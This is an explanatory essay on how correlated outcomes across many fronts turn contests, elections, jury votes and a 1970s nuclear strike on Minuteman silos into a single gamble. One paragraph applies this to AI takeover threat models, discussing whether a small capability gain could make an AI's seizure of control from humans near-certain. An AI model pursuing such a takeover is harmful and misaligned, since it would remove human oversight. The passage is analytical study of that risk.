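# How correlated outcomes turn a contest on many fronts into a single gamble

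## Why a small edge becomes decisive when there are many fronts

A contest on many fronts is a struggle between two sides whose overall result depends on smaller struggles, called *fronts*, each with its own winner. Political parties fight an election district by district, and firms race each other on several research projects at once. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) gives another example, the litigation between Apple and Samsung, in which American courts ruled on several smartphone patents together. A *winning rule* sets the share of fronts a side must win to win overall. Under majority rule, a side needs more than half. In other contests, it needs four fifths of the fronts, all of them, or just one.

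The *front odds*, written p, are one side's chance of winning a single front, before anyone knows anything about causes that several fronts might share. The *overall odds* are that side's chance of winning the whole contest. If there are many fronts and each is decided independently, a side with front odds slightly above 1/2 almost always wins overall. But real fronts often share causes, such as a hidden flaw in every weapon or an alarm that alerts every defender, and then a side can win or lose most of its fronts together.

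Tennis shows how a small edge on each point can become a large edge in matches. Roger Federer told graduating students that he had won almost 80% of his 1,526 singles matches but only 54% of the points he played (Dartmouth, 2024). Simple arithmetic gives a similar result, since a player who wins each of 111 independent points with probability 0.54 takes the majority of them 80% of the time. The comparison is loose because a tennis match is not decided by a simple majority of points, and the 54% pools weak opponents with strong ones.

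### The odds on a single front

Economists usually get front odds from a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the two sides' strengths or efforts into each side's chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, survey a whole family of these. The most common is the one Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which is spending aimed at winning privileges such as a monopoly:

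p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Here x is one side's effort and y is the other's. Rearranging the formula shows that only the ratio x/y matters: p/(1 − p) = (x/y)^r. Equal efforts give p = 0.5 for any r.

The exponent r sets how strongly effort affects the result. If one side puts in twice as much effort as the other, it wins the front 59% of the time with r = 0.5, 67% with r = 1, and 89% with r = 3. As r falls toward zero, the result approaches a coin flip, whatever effort each side puts in. As r grows without limit, the side with even slightly more effort becomes certain to win. Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that Lanchester's equations, a standard model of military combat from the First World War, amount to this extreme case.

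Hirshleifer also thought the ratio form was wrong for many real fights. Under it, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent who commits anything at all, so neither peace nor surrender can be an equilibrium, yet both happen. The paper's alternative makes p depend on the difference between the two efforts, through an S-shaped logistic curve. Which form is right matters a lot for predicting how much effort the sides will choose, but much less for the step from one front to many, because that step takes p as given.

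### From one front to many

Suppose the number of fronts n is odd, so that nobody can tie, and whoever wins most of them wins the contest. The fronts are independent, and one side has the same front odds p on each. Equal odds are a simplification with some theoretical support. Kuang and Lu (2026) proved in *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* that when the fronts are identical and r is at most 1, two contestants who play their best strategies each spread their effort evenly.

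Now pick out one particular pattern of results in which the side wins k fronts and loses the other n − k. Because the fronts are independent, the probability of that pattern is a plain product, p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The number of different patterns with k wins is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k things from n. Multiplying the two gives the chance of exactly k wins, the binomial distribution. The overall odds are the sum over every k that makes a majority:

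overall odds = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

With three fronts and p = 0.6, the side wins all three with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so it wins at least two with probability 0.648. The same method works for larger numbers of fronts, but the calculation needs a computer.

| Front odds | 11 fronts | 101 fronts | 1,001 fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
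| 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 | above 0.9999 |

In Tullock's formula with r = 1, a side that exerts 22% more effort than its opponent has a 0.55 chance of winning each front, and a side that exerts 50% more has a 0.60 chance. With 22% more effort, a side has barely better than even odds on one front, but it wins 84% of contests with 101 fronts and practically all contests with 1,001.

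*Steepening* is this tendency of the overall odds to move toward 0 or 1 as the number of independent fronts grows. It hurts the weaker side exactly as much as it helps the stronger one. With 101 fronts, a side with p = 0.45 has overall odds of 0.16. Steepening also occurs under other winning rules, but around a different value of p. If a side must win 81 of 101 fronts, roughly four fifths, its overall odds are about 0.14 at p = 0.75 and about 0.93 at p = 0.85. A side with p = 0.6 is nearly certain to win a majority but has almost no chance of winning 81 fronts.

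### Condorcet's voters

The Marquis de Condorcet published the same calculation for votes in 1785, with voters in place of fronts and correct votes in place of victories. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, if each voter is right with a probability above one half, and the voters err independently, then a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) gives a compact proof that applies unchanged to fronts.

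Their first step is to add two fronts to an odd number n. The new pair can change the overall result only if the margin was a single front. A side that was one behind goes ahead if it wins both new fronts, which happens with probability p². A side that was one ahead falls behind if it loses both, with probability (1 − p)². Weighting each event by how often it arises, and writing n as 2m + 1, the net gain is

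C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) × (2p − 1)

At p = 0.6, going from one front to three raises the favourite's chance of winning by 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, from 0.6 to the 0.648 found above. The last factor in the expression is positive exactly when p is above one half, and the other factors are all positive. So every extra pair of fronts raises the favourite's chance, however small the edge.

### Why luck averages out

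The favourite's odds could keep rising without approaching certainty, so we also need to look at its lead, the number of fronts it wins minus the number it loses. The expected lead is n(2p − 1), which grows in proportion to n. The standard deviation, which measures the usual size of the luck around that expectation, is 2√(np(1 − p)). It grows only with the square root of n, because good luck on one front tends to cancel bad luck on another, and more of this cancelling happens as the number of fronts increases.

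At p = 0.55 with 11 fronts, the expected lead is 1.1 fronts and the standard deviation is 3.3, so luck matters more than the edge. With 101 fronts, both numbers are about 10. With 1,001 fronts, the expected lead is 100 and the standard deviation is about 31, so an upset requires a deviation of more than three standard deviations. Shteingart and colleagues use this comparison to show that the chance of an upset is at most 4p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²). This bound is loose. At p = 0.6 with 101 fronts, it allows a 24% chance when the true figure is about 2%. But it shrinks to zero as n grows, which is enough to prove the theorem.

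Halving a side's edge on each front quadruples the number of fronts needed for the same overall odds. A side with an edge of five percentage points wins 84% of contests with about 100 fronts. With an edge of one point, it needs about 2,500 fronts to win as often.

### How steep the curve gets

A graph of the overall odds against p, the odds on each front, is an S-shaped curve through the point where both equal one half. The slope there measures how much a small change in p changes the overall odds. Cerf (2024), in *The pivotal set of a Boolean function*, derives this slope from a general result, the Margulis–Russo formula. A front is *pivotal* if reversing its result would reverse the overall result. Under majority rule, this happens only when the other fronts split evenly. If p rises by a tiny amount on every front, each front turns from a loss into a win with that tiny probability, and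 the change affects the overall result only if the front is pivotal. The overall odds therefore rise by the tiny amount times the expected number of pivotal fronts, so the slope equals that expected number.

At p = 1/2, any given front is pivotal with a probability close to √(2/(πn)). Multiplying by n fronts gives a slope of about √(2n/π), which is 2.6 for 11 fronts, 8 for 101 and 25 for 1,001. The slope rises because the number of fronts grows faster than each front's chance of being pivotal falls. With 101 fronts and evenly matched sides, one extra percentage point of front odds adds about eight points to the overall odds. Cerf adds that majority rule maximises the expected number of pivotal fronts, a result of Friedgut and Kalai, so no other winning rule has a steeper slope at even odds than about √(2n/π).

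The range of p that leaves the overall result uncertain narrows as the number of fronts grows. With 11 fronts, a side's chance of winning overall rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from about 0.32 to 0.68. With 101 fronts, the same rise takes p from about 0.44 to 0.56, and with 1,001 fronts, from about 0.48 to 0.52. When r = 1, that last range corresponds to a side making between about 8% less and 8% more effort than its opponent.

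Adding independent fronts has much the same effect as raising r. Near parity, a contest with n fronts behaves like a single front with exponent r√(2n/π). With r = 1 and 101 fronts, the equivalent exponent is about 8. With enough fronts, the overall contest comes close to Lanchester's step, even though each front is noisy.

### The assumption of independence

All of this assumes that the fronts are independent, meaning that the result on one front gives no information about the result on another. The derivation used this assumption when it multiplied the probabilities of separate fronts together, and again when it let good and bad luck cancel. The expected lead does not depend on it. If p is 0.55 on each of 101 fronts, a side wins 55.55 on average, whether or not the fronts are independent. Independence affects how far the actual number of wins is likely to be from that average.

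Contest theorists know they are assuming independence. Kuang, Lu and Zhu (2026) state in *Dividing the Spoils* that the results of the battles are independent once the players have chosen their efforts. An observer who doesn't know those efforts may still have reason to expect the results to move together. Kuang and Lu find that contestants sometimes do best to choose their total effort at random and then spread it evenly, so a high draw raises their odds in every battle. Many real contests have more obvious links. If one jury hears every patent claim in a lawsuit, its opinion of a single witness can affect all the verdicts.

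The *outcome correlation* measures the strength of such links. It is the correlation between winning one front and winning another. It equals 0 for independent fronts and 1 for fronts that always have the same result. For two fronts with the same front odds p,

outcome correlation = (chance of winning both − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Suppose a side's probability p of winning is 0.6 on each of two fronts. If the outcomes are independent, the side wins both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If both fronts always go the same way, it wins both with probability 0.6. If the correlation between the outcomes is 0.5, the probability is halfway between, at 0.48.

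| Outcome correlation | Win both | Win one, lose one | Lose both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |

The side wins each front 60% of the time in every row, so someone who watched only one front could not tell the rows apart. The rows differ in how often the side wins some fronts and loses others. These split results let good and bad luck cancel out. At a correlation of 1 the results never split, so the side's chance of winning the contest stays at 60% however many fronts there are.

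Some arguments about the risk of an AI system seizing control from humans involve a similarly abrupt change in odds. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, expected only "a very narrow range of AI capability" between systems too weak to frighten people and systems that would succeed at takeover if they tried. The post does not argue from many fronts, but the steepening effect of many fronts would be a reason to expect such a narrow range. If takeover requires winning on many independent fronts, a modest gain in relative power could raise the odds of success from almost none to near certainty. This reasoning assumes the fronts are independent, so correlation between them is an objection to it.

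## How a shared factor removes the steepening

Outcomes on different fronts are rarely perfectly correlated, but even a weak correlation can undo most of what the favourite gains from having many fronts. Suppose an army uses one radio code on all 101 fronts of a campaign. With probability 2/3 the code is secure, and the army wins each front with probability 0.7. With probability 1/3 the enemy has broken the code, and the army wins each front with probability 0.4. Its overall chance of winning any given front is therefore 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.6. If the fronts were independent, that chance would give the army a majority 98% of the time, but with the shared code it wins a majority only 67% of the time.

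If the code is secure, the army almost always wins the majority, and if the enemy has broken it, the army almost always loses. Its overall odds are therefore close to 2/3, the probability that the code is secure. Another 900 fronts would barely change these odds, because adding fronts averages out only the luck that differs from front to front, and every front uses the same code. The correlation between outcomes in this example is only 0.08.

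### The general rule

Let Θ (theta) be a side's chance of winning a front given the state of the shared factor. In the example, Θ is 0.7 or 0.4. When the state is unknown, Θ is random, and its average is the front odds p.

Given Θ, the fronts are independent, because Θ already reflects everything they share. The binomial formula for independent fronts therefore applies, with Θ in place of p. As the number of fronts grows, the side's chance of winning the majority approaches 1 if Θ is above 1/2 and 0 if Θ is below 1/2. If Θ is exactly 1/2, the chance stays at 1/2. Weighting these three results by their probabilities gives the overall odds with very many fronts:

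overall odds → Pr(Θ > 1/2) + ½ × Pr(Θ = 1/2)

The second term is usually zero. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) derives this limit for juries, and *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves a version for groups of unreliable problem-solvers.

The front odds are the average of Θ, whereas the overall odds depend on how often Θ is above one half. The steepening occurs with independent fronts because Θ always equals p, so it is either always or never above one half, and the overall odds go to 1 or 0. Once Θ varies, the overall odds can settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

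Correlation has this effect only if the shared factor sometimes pushes the favourite's odds on each front below one half. Suppose Θ is 0.52 with probability 0.8 and 0.92 with probability 0.2. The front odds are again 0.6, and the outcome correlation is 0.11, higher than in the radio example. But Θ never drops below one half, so the overall odds still approach 1, though more slowly, reaching about 0.92 with 1,001 fronts. Aksu says of voters that a shared factor of this kind only delays the majority's convergence on the right answer.

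### Whether such a Θ exists

In the radio example the shared factor was plain. In most contests nobody can list everything that the fronts have in common, so it is not obvious that a suitable Θ exists. A theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 shows that one does exist for an endless sequence of *exchangeable* fronts. Fronts are exchangeable when the probability of a pattern of wins and losses depends only on how many wins it contains, and not on which fronts they fall on. Θ is then a random quantity equal to the share of fronts that the side would win in the long run. Given Θ, the fronts are independent and the side wins each with probability Θ. So an analyst who has no reason to treat one front differently from another can use the rule above without identifying the shared factor.

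Θ also explains the outcome correlation. The chance of winning two particular fronts is the average of Θ², and subtracting p² leaves the variance of Θ. Therefore

outcome correlation = variance of Θ / (p(1 − p))

De Finetti's theorem cannot cover fronts with negative correlation, because a variance is never negative, but a fixed number of fronts can be negatively correlated. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) describes a jury in which a bare majority always votes correctly, with every such majority equally likely. An army would be in the same position if it had just enough troops to take 51 of 101 fronts and chose them at random. Its front odds would be 0.505, the outcome correlation would be −0.01, and it would win the contest every time.

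The shared factor can also be something the observer doesn't know about the two sides. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, considered voters who all have the same unknown chance of being right. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that this chance exceeds one half. An observer who is unsure which side is stronger should also treat the fronts as correlated, since a win on one front suggests that the winner is stronger on the others. This kind of correlation flattens only the observer's forecast. If the fronts are otherwise independent, the overall odds still change steeply with the sides' true relative strength.

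### What jury theorists found

Jury theorists reached these results while trying to repair Condorcet's theorem, which implies that a large enough electorate is practically infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is imminent. The economists never talk to each other, but they read the same statistics and rely on the same theories, so whatever misleads one will probably mislead the others. If they all tend to get the same 80% of the government's questions right and the other 20% wrong, a very large panel is right 80% of the time. Adding more economists cannot raise that figure, but giving them better statistics could.

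Krishna Ladha had applied de Finetti's theorem to juries in 1993. Ladha assumed that Θ has one of a few convenient distributions, such as a symmetric one with a single peak above one half, and concluded that a majority is more likely to be right than a single juror. Dietrich and Spiekermann replaced this list with the broader condition that, for any distance t, Θ is at least as likely to equal 1/2 + t as 1/2 − t. (For continuous distributions, the condition compares probability densities.) Under that condition, adding voters never lowers the majority's chance of being right, although the chance generally levels off below 1. The radio example breaks the condition because Θ can be 0.4 but never 0.6. In that example, the army's chance of winning overall falls slightly as fronts are added, from 0.70 with 11 fronts to 0.67 with 101.

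An earlier result of Ladha's, from 1992, requires much less information. Let d be the expected number of wins minus half the number of fronts, and σ² the variance of the number of wins. In the form that Arrhenius and Markström give, the overall odds are at least

d² / (σ² + d²)

The variance depends only on the front odds and the correlations between pairs of fronts. With independent fronts, d² grows with the square of n and σ² only in proportion to n, so the bound approaches 1. If the average outcome correlation stays above zero, σ² also grows with the square of n, and the bound levels off below 1. In the radio example it levels off at 1/3, although the true figure is 2/3. Condorcet's conclusion still holds for correlated fronts if the average correlation shrinks toward zero as fronts are added. This happens when each front is linked only to its neighbours, because most pairs of fronts are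 then far apart.

Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, looked for a condition that does not mention Θ. They define a voter's *effect* as the chance of overall victory given that voter's support minus the chance given that voter's opposition. This equals the chance that the voter is pivotal when voters are independent, but the two can differ greatly when voters share a cause. On 101 independent fronts with p = 0.6, winning a particular front rather than losing it raises the army's chance of overall victory by about one percentage point. With the shared radio code, that chance is 78% given a win on the front and 51% given a loss. The front is pivotal less than 1% of the time, so the gap arises almost entirely because a win is evidence that the code is secure.

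Häggström and colleagues proved that under majority rule, if no front has an effect greater than δ, the overall odds are at least 1 − δ × p(1 − p)/(p − 1/2). At p = 0.6 this is 1 − 2.4δ. The converse also holds, because a side nearly certain to win overall remains so after losing one front. So the favourite's overall odds approach 1 exactly when an observer can learn almost nothing about who will win the contest from the result of a single front.

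### A shared factor that varies smoothly

To find out how much steepening remains, we need a distribution for Θ. The usual choice is the one-factor normal model, which credit risk analysts call the Vasicek model and use for loans that default together. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) applies it to panels of AI models that vote on whether to approve a claim or a piece of code.

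Give each front an amount of bad luck, made up of a shared part W and a local part ε:

bad luck on front i = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε_i

W and all the ε's are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The *latent correlation* ρ is the correlation between the bad luck on any two fronts. The side wins a front if its bad luck there does not exceed a cushion of Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. At p = 0.6, the cushion is 0.253. The weights keep the variance of bad luck on each front at 1, so the front odds are p whatever ρ is.

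A side wins the majority when its bad luck on the median front is within the cushion. With more and more fronts, the median of the local parts settles at zero, because about half of them are positive and half negative. The shared part has the same variance, ρ, however many fronts there are. So the side wins overall when √ρ × W is below Φ⁻¹(p), and

overall odds → Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Li and Hai give a similar formula for winning rules other than a majority. The table shows the overall odds under majority rule with a very large number of fronts. Its last column gives the slope at p = 1/2.

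| Latent correlation ρ | p = 0.55 | p = 0.60 | p = 0.80 | Slope at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 | above 0.999 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.996 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |

If the fronts were independent, every entry in the three middle columns would be 1. Small correlations cause most of the drop in the favourite's chance of winning. At p = 0.6, raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 lowers that chance by 21 percentage points, while raising ρ from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by only another four. A strong favourite keeps more of its advantage. At ρ = 0.25, a side with front odds of 0.8 reduces its risk of defeat from 20% on a single front to 5% on countless fronts, while a side with odds of 0.6 reduces it only from 40% to 31%.

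The slope at p = 1/2 is exactly 1/√ρ. With n independent fronts, it is about √(2n/π), which grows without limit. The two slopes are equal when n = π/(2ρ), so at ρ = 0.25, infinitely many correlated fronts produce a curve about as steep as six independent ones. The overall chance of winning then rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from 0.26 to 0.74. With 1,001 independent fronts, the same rise happens between p = 0.48 and p = 0.52.

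The outcomes on two fronts are less correlated than the luck behind them (the latent correlation), because reducing a quantity of luck to a win or a loss discards information. At p = 0.6, a latent correlation of 0.25 produces an outcome correlation of 0.16, and a latent correlation of 0.5 produces an outcome correlation of 0.33.

### A shock that settles every front

The normal model suits a shared factor that can take any value, such as the quality of an army's training. Other shared factors are events that either happen or don't. Suppose a shock occurs with probability c and settles every front together, so that the side wins them all with probability p and loses them all with probability 1 − p. Without a shock, the fronts are independent and the side wins each with probability p. In this all-or-nothing model, Θ is 1 with probability cp, 0 with probability c(1 − p), and p otherwise. Its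 variance is c × p(1 − p), so the outcome correlation is c.

With many fronts, a side with p above 1/2 wins whenever there is no shock, and with probability p when there is one:

overall odds → cp + (1 − c) for p above 1/2

overall odds → cp for p below 1/2

With c = 0.25, raising p from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the chance of winning overall from 0.12 to 0.88. The jump at p = 1/2 shrinks from 1 to 1 − c but does not disappear. In the normal model with the same outcome correlation, the same change in p adds only about three percentage points to that chance.

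With very many fronts, a small rise in p changes the winner only when the shared factor has left the two sides almost exactly level. In the normal model this is never very likely, because Θ is spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. In the all-or-nothing model, Θ equals p with probability 1 − c, so all of that probability moves from below one half to above it when p does. A shared factor therefore smooths out the steepening only if it varies when the sides are close. Rare catastrophes give the weaker side a minimum chance of winning, but the threshold stays at one half.

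Jury theorists have studied a related case in which voters copy an opinion leader. In the version that *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes, each voter adopts the leader's vote with probability π and otherwise follows their own judgement. Suppose the leader and the voters each have a 0.6 chance of being right. If the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.6 × (1 − π). If π is below 1/6, this probability is above one half, so a large electorate overrules its leader's mistakes and is almost always right. If π is even slightly above 1/6, the electorate is right only when the leader is, so its chance of being right drops to 0.6. The outcome correlation is π², which is less than 0.03 when π is 1/6.

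### The effective number of fronts

Writers on correlated votes often summarise correlation as an *effective number*, the number of independent fronts whose average would vary as much as that of the correlated ones. To derive it, count each win as 1 and each loss as 0, so that a single result has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the number of wins is the sum of the n variances plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and each covariance is the outcome correlation times p(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of fronts won:

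p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × outcome correlation) / n

For independent fronts this would be p(1 − p)/n. Matching the two gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × outcome correlation)

As n grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1 divided by the outcome correlation. In Aksu's example, the average of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 varies about as much as that of ten independent voters. For 101 fronts, an outcome correlation of 0.01 halves the effective number to about 50, and a correlation of 0.25 reduces it to about 4.

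If the correlation differs from pair to pair, the same formula works with the average over all pairs. In a line of 1,001 fronts, where each has a correlation of 0.2 with its immediate neighbours and none with the rest, the average correlation is 0.0004 and the effective number of fronts is about 715. Correlations like these reduce the favourite's chance of winning very little.

The formula uses the outcome correlation, which is easy to confuse with the latent correlation because Aksu uses the same symbol for both. At even odds, a latent correlation of 0.25 corresponds to an outcome correlation of 0.16, so the ceiling is 6.2 fronts. Using the latent correlation by mistake would give 4. The correct ceiling is close to the six independent fronts that matched the slope of the normal model. In that model, the effective number is a good guide to the curve's steepness near even odds.

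### The same correlation can give very different odds

Outside the normal model, the effective number can be very misleading. All three sides in the next table have front odds of 0.6 and an outcome correlation between 0.22 and 0.25, so their effective numbers cannot exceed about four or five.

| Distribution of Θ | Outcome correlation | Overall odds with countless fronts |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing shock with c = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
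| Normal model with ρ = 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 0.45 with probability 0.7, 0.95 with probability 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

With four or five independent fronts, a side with p = 0.6 would have roughly a two-thirds chance of winning overall, close to the figure for the normal model. It would need about 40 independent fronts to raise that chance to 0.90. No number of independent fronts could lower it to 0.30.

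The side with overall odds of 0.30 wins most fronts on average but loses most contests. In three cases out of ten it wins an average of 95% of the fronts, and in the other seven it wins an average of 45%. When there are only a few fronts, chance often gives it a majority even in those seven cases, but this happens less often as fronts are added. Its overall odds fall from 0.60 on one front to 0.56 on 11, 0.41 on 101 and 0.30 on 1,001. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a similar example with voters who are right 99% of the time on easy questions and 49% of the time on hard ones. If half the questions are easy, a single voter is right 74% of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only half the time.

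A shared factor can lower a side's overall odds only so far. Let q be the probability that Θ exceeds one half. Θ is at most 1 in those cases and at most 1/2 in the others, so its average p cannot exceed q + (1 − q)/2. Rearranging gives q ≥ 2p − 1. In the limit, a side with front odds of 0.6 therefore has overall odds of at least 0.2, and a side with front odds of 0.9 has at least 0.8.

Even with three voters, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often the majority is right. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) considers three voters who are each right with probability 0.75 and whose votes have a correlation of 0.2 in every pair. The majority is right with a probability anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, depending on how all three votes vary together. With independent votes the probability would be 0.84, so positive correlation between pairs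 can even help the favourite. For large juries whose members are only moderately competent, Zaigraev and Kaniovski (2009), in *Bounds on the Competence of a Homogeneous Jury*, found that the lower end of the range can fall below one half.

Measuring how often pairs of fronts go the same way is therefore not enough to determine the overall odds, which depend on how often the shared factor puts the side below the winning line. The best evidence on that is how the share of fronts won has varied across whole contests. Without such a record, the analyst has to argue for a particular distribution from knowledge of the cause.

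### Shocks that hit both sides equally

A shared factor matters only if it changes the sides' relative strength. A hard winter may slow both armies on every front, making their performance rise and fall together, but if it slows them equally, neither gains. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen relied on this cancellation in their 1981 theory of promotion tournaments, where a bad year for the whole company lowers every worker's output without changing who comes first.

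Which shocks cancel completely depends on the contest success function. In Tullock's formula, only the ratio of the two efforts matters, so a shock that halves both efforts leaves the probability of winning each front unchanged. In Hirshleifer's alternative, the difference between the efforts matters, so the same shock moves the probability toward 50%. In a simple version, the stronger side wins a front with probability 0.88 when the efforts are 6 and 4, and 0.73 when they are 3 and 2. This makes the fronts slightly correlated, but the stronger side is favored in both cases, so Θ stays above one half, and with enough fronts that side still wins almost every contest.

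Usually the cancellation is only partial. Suppose each side's strength on all fronts contains a shared shock with variance s², and the correlation between the two sides' shocks is k. The difference between the shocks has variance 2s²(1 − k). If k is 0.9, this is one tenth of the variance that two independent shocks would produce. Analysts should therefore estimate ρ from the difference between the sides. If they study one side alone, they may find large shared shocks that hardly affect the contest.

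### When the contest is really one gamble

A contest on many fronts is exactly equivalent to a single lottery with odds p only if the outcome correlation is 1, which means Θ is always 0 or 1. The normal model approaches this case as ρ goes to 1.

With a lower correlation, the contest still turns into one gamble as the number of fronts grows, but the chance of winning it is Pr(Θ > 1/2) rather than p. The winner also need not win every front. The army with the secure radio code, for example, wins about 70% of its fronts.

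With a finite number of fronts, the single gamble is an approximation, because local luck still matters when Θ is close to one half. That luck typically shifts the share of fronts won by about 1/(2√n), or five percentage points with 101 fronts and 1.6 points with 1,001. In the normal model with p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.25, Θ is within ten points of one half in about 30% of contests, so with 101 fronts local luck can change the result in many of them. But it helps the side about as often as it hurts, and the side's overall chance of winning with 101 fronts is already 0.69, the same as the limit to two decimal places.

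The approximation can be much worse in the all-or-nothing model. With p = 0.51 and c = 0.25, the limit is 0.88, but Θ is 0.51 in three quarters of all contests, and an edge that small is decisive only with very many fronts. The overall probability of winning is only 0.56 with 101 fronts and 0.68 with 1,001.

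## Missile silos, minefields and state elections

During the 1970s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most of the United States' land-based nuclear missiles in a surprise attack. The missiles, called Minuteman, stood in 1,000 underground concrete silos. Each silo was a front, because an attacker would have to destroy it separately. To win, the attacker would have to destroy some large share of the 1,000, since the United States could fire back any missiles that survived. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) argued that the usual estimates of such an attack left out the uncertainties that all the silos shared.

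### A strike on a thousand silos

The usual calculation began with a single warhead. The Soviet missiles that worried American planners most carried warheads of about 550 kilotons, which could destroy a silo from about 300 metres away. American analysts estimated that half of these warheads would land within 250 metres of the target, a distance known as the *circular error probable*. If the misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped way, the chance that a warhead lands within 300 metres is

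1 − 0.5^((300/250)²) = 0.63

Two warheads both miss the same silo with probability 0.37² = 0.14, so a pair destroys it 86% of the time. At that rate, 2,000 warheads would destroy nearly 90% of the silos. But Bunn and Tsipis thought only about 75% of Soviet missiles would work. That lowers a single warhead's chance of destroying a silo to 0.75 × 0.63 = 0.47 and a pair's chance to 72%, close to the figure the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were quoting.

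Suppose the attacker needs to destroy two thirds of the silos. If each silo is an independent front with a 0.72 chance of being destroyed, the attacker destroys 720 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. Falling short of the required 667 would take a result almost four standard deviations below average, so success would be practically certain.

Bunn and Tsipis objected that some errors would affect much of the attacking force at once. Most errors in a missile's flight vary randomly from one missile to the next, so an attack with 2,000 warheads amounts to 2,000 independent trials of them. Their average is very predictable, like the average of 2,000 rolls of a die. Other errors push many warheads in the same direction. If a map puts one silo 20 metres south of its true position, it probably misplaces the neighbouring silos too. Missiles launched from nearby sites pass through the same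 irregularities in the Earth's gravity, and warheads falling on the same area meet the same winds. The resulting distance between the target and the average point of impact is called the *bias*, and the attack is only one trial for all the warheads that share a bias.

A bias of less than about 100 metres makes little difference, because a warhead can miss by three times that distance and still destroy the silo. A bias of 185 metres lowers the share of silos destroyed from 72% to 62%, and one of about 280 metres lowers it to 50%.

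The attacker could also be wrong about the accuracy, reliability and explosive power of its weapons, or about the strength of the silos. It relies on a single estimate of each for the whole attack. Bunn and Tsipis calculated what would happen if each of these factors turned out somewhat worse for the attacker than expected.

| What the attacker misjudged | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
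| Typical miss is 10% larger | 66% |
| Missiles are 10% less reliable | 67% |
| Explosive power is 25% lower | 66% |
| Silos are 20% stronger | 68% |
| All four, with light fratricide | 45% |

*Fratricide* is the damage that radiation, wind and dust from one warhead's explosion do to warheads arriving later. Recalculating from the same figures gives about 52% for the four misjudgements without fratricide. The 45% includes no bias, and adding a bias of about 280 metres lowers it to 31%.

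If luck on individual silos were the only uncertainty, destroying just 450 of them would be 19 standard deviations below the expected number. Bunn and Tsipis did not say how likely the misjudgements were, and they conceded that all four might be unlikely to go badly together. If each misjudgement in the table is a typical error (one standard deviation) and the four are independent, together they would typically move the share of silos destroyed by about 11 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points from luck on individual silos. The chance of destroying at least two thirds of the silos would drop from near certainty to about 70%. The correlation between silo outcomes would be less than 0.06, but that is enough to reduce the effective number of silos from 1,000 to about 18.

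Bunn and Tsipis concluded that an attack would probably destroy "between 50 and 90 percent" of the missiles, and that nobody could honestly be more precise. They also saw that this uncertainty might not protect the silos for long. If Soviet missiles became twice as accurate, an attack would destroy more than 80% of the silos even with the unfavourable values and some fratricide. Shared misjudgements would still reduce the damage, but no longer by enough to bring the share of silos destroyed below two thirds.

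### What peacetime tests could settle

A country can reduce some of these uncertainties by test-firing its own missiles. But a missile often cost more than $10 million, so the United States typically tested a new type only 25 to 30 times at first, and then five to ten times a year. If a missile works 75% of the time, an estimate of its reliability from 30 launches has a standard error of about eight percentage points, roughly the size of the reliability misjudgement in the table.

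More test launches would reduce this error, but the tests would still differ from a war. American test warheads came down over Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll with some of the calmest air in the world. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, whereas many wartime flights would cover nearly 10,000, over parts of the Earth with different gravity. A real attack would also need several hundred people to launch on time, and nobody could know how they would behave. If any of these differences made the planner's estimate wrong, it would be wrong for the whole force.

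The strength of the silos was even harder to establish. An attacker may discover such a flaw by testing its methods on the real target, but Soviet planners could not test a warhead on a Minuteman silo. Even the Americans had never exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion. They relied on structural theory and on scale models tested with chemical explosives. Engineers estimated that the silos could withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch, but the atmospheric nuclear tests, which both countries had stopped in the early 1960s, had produced little data on pressures above 200.

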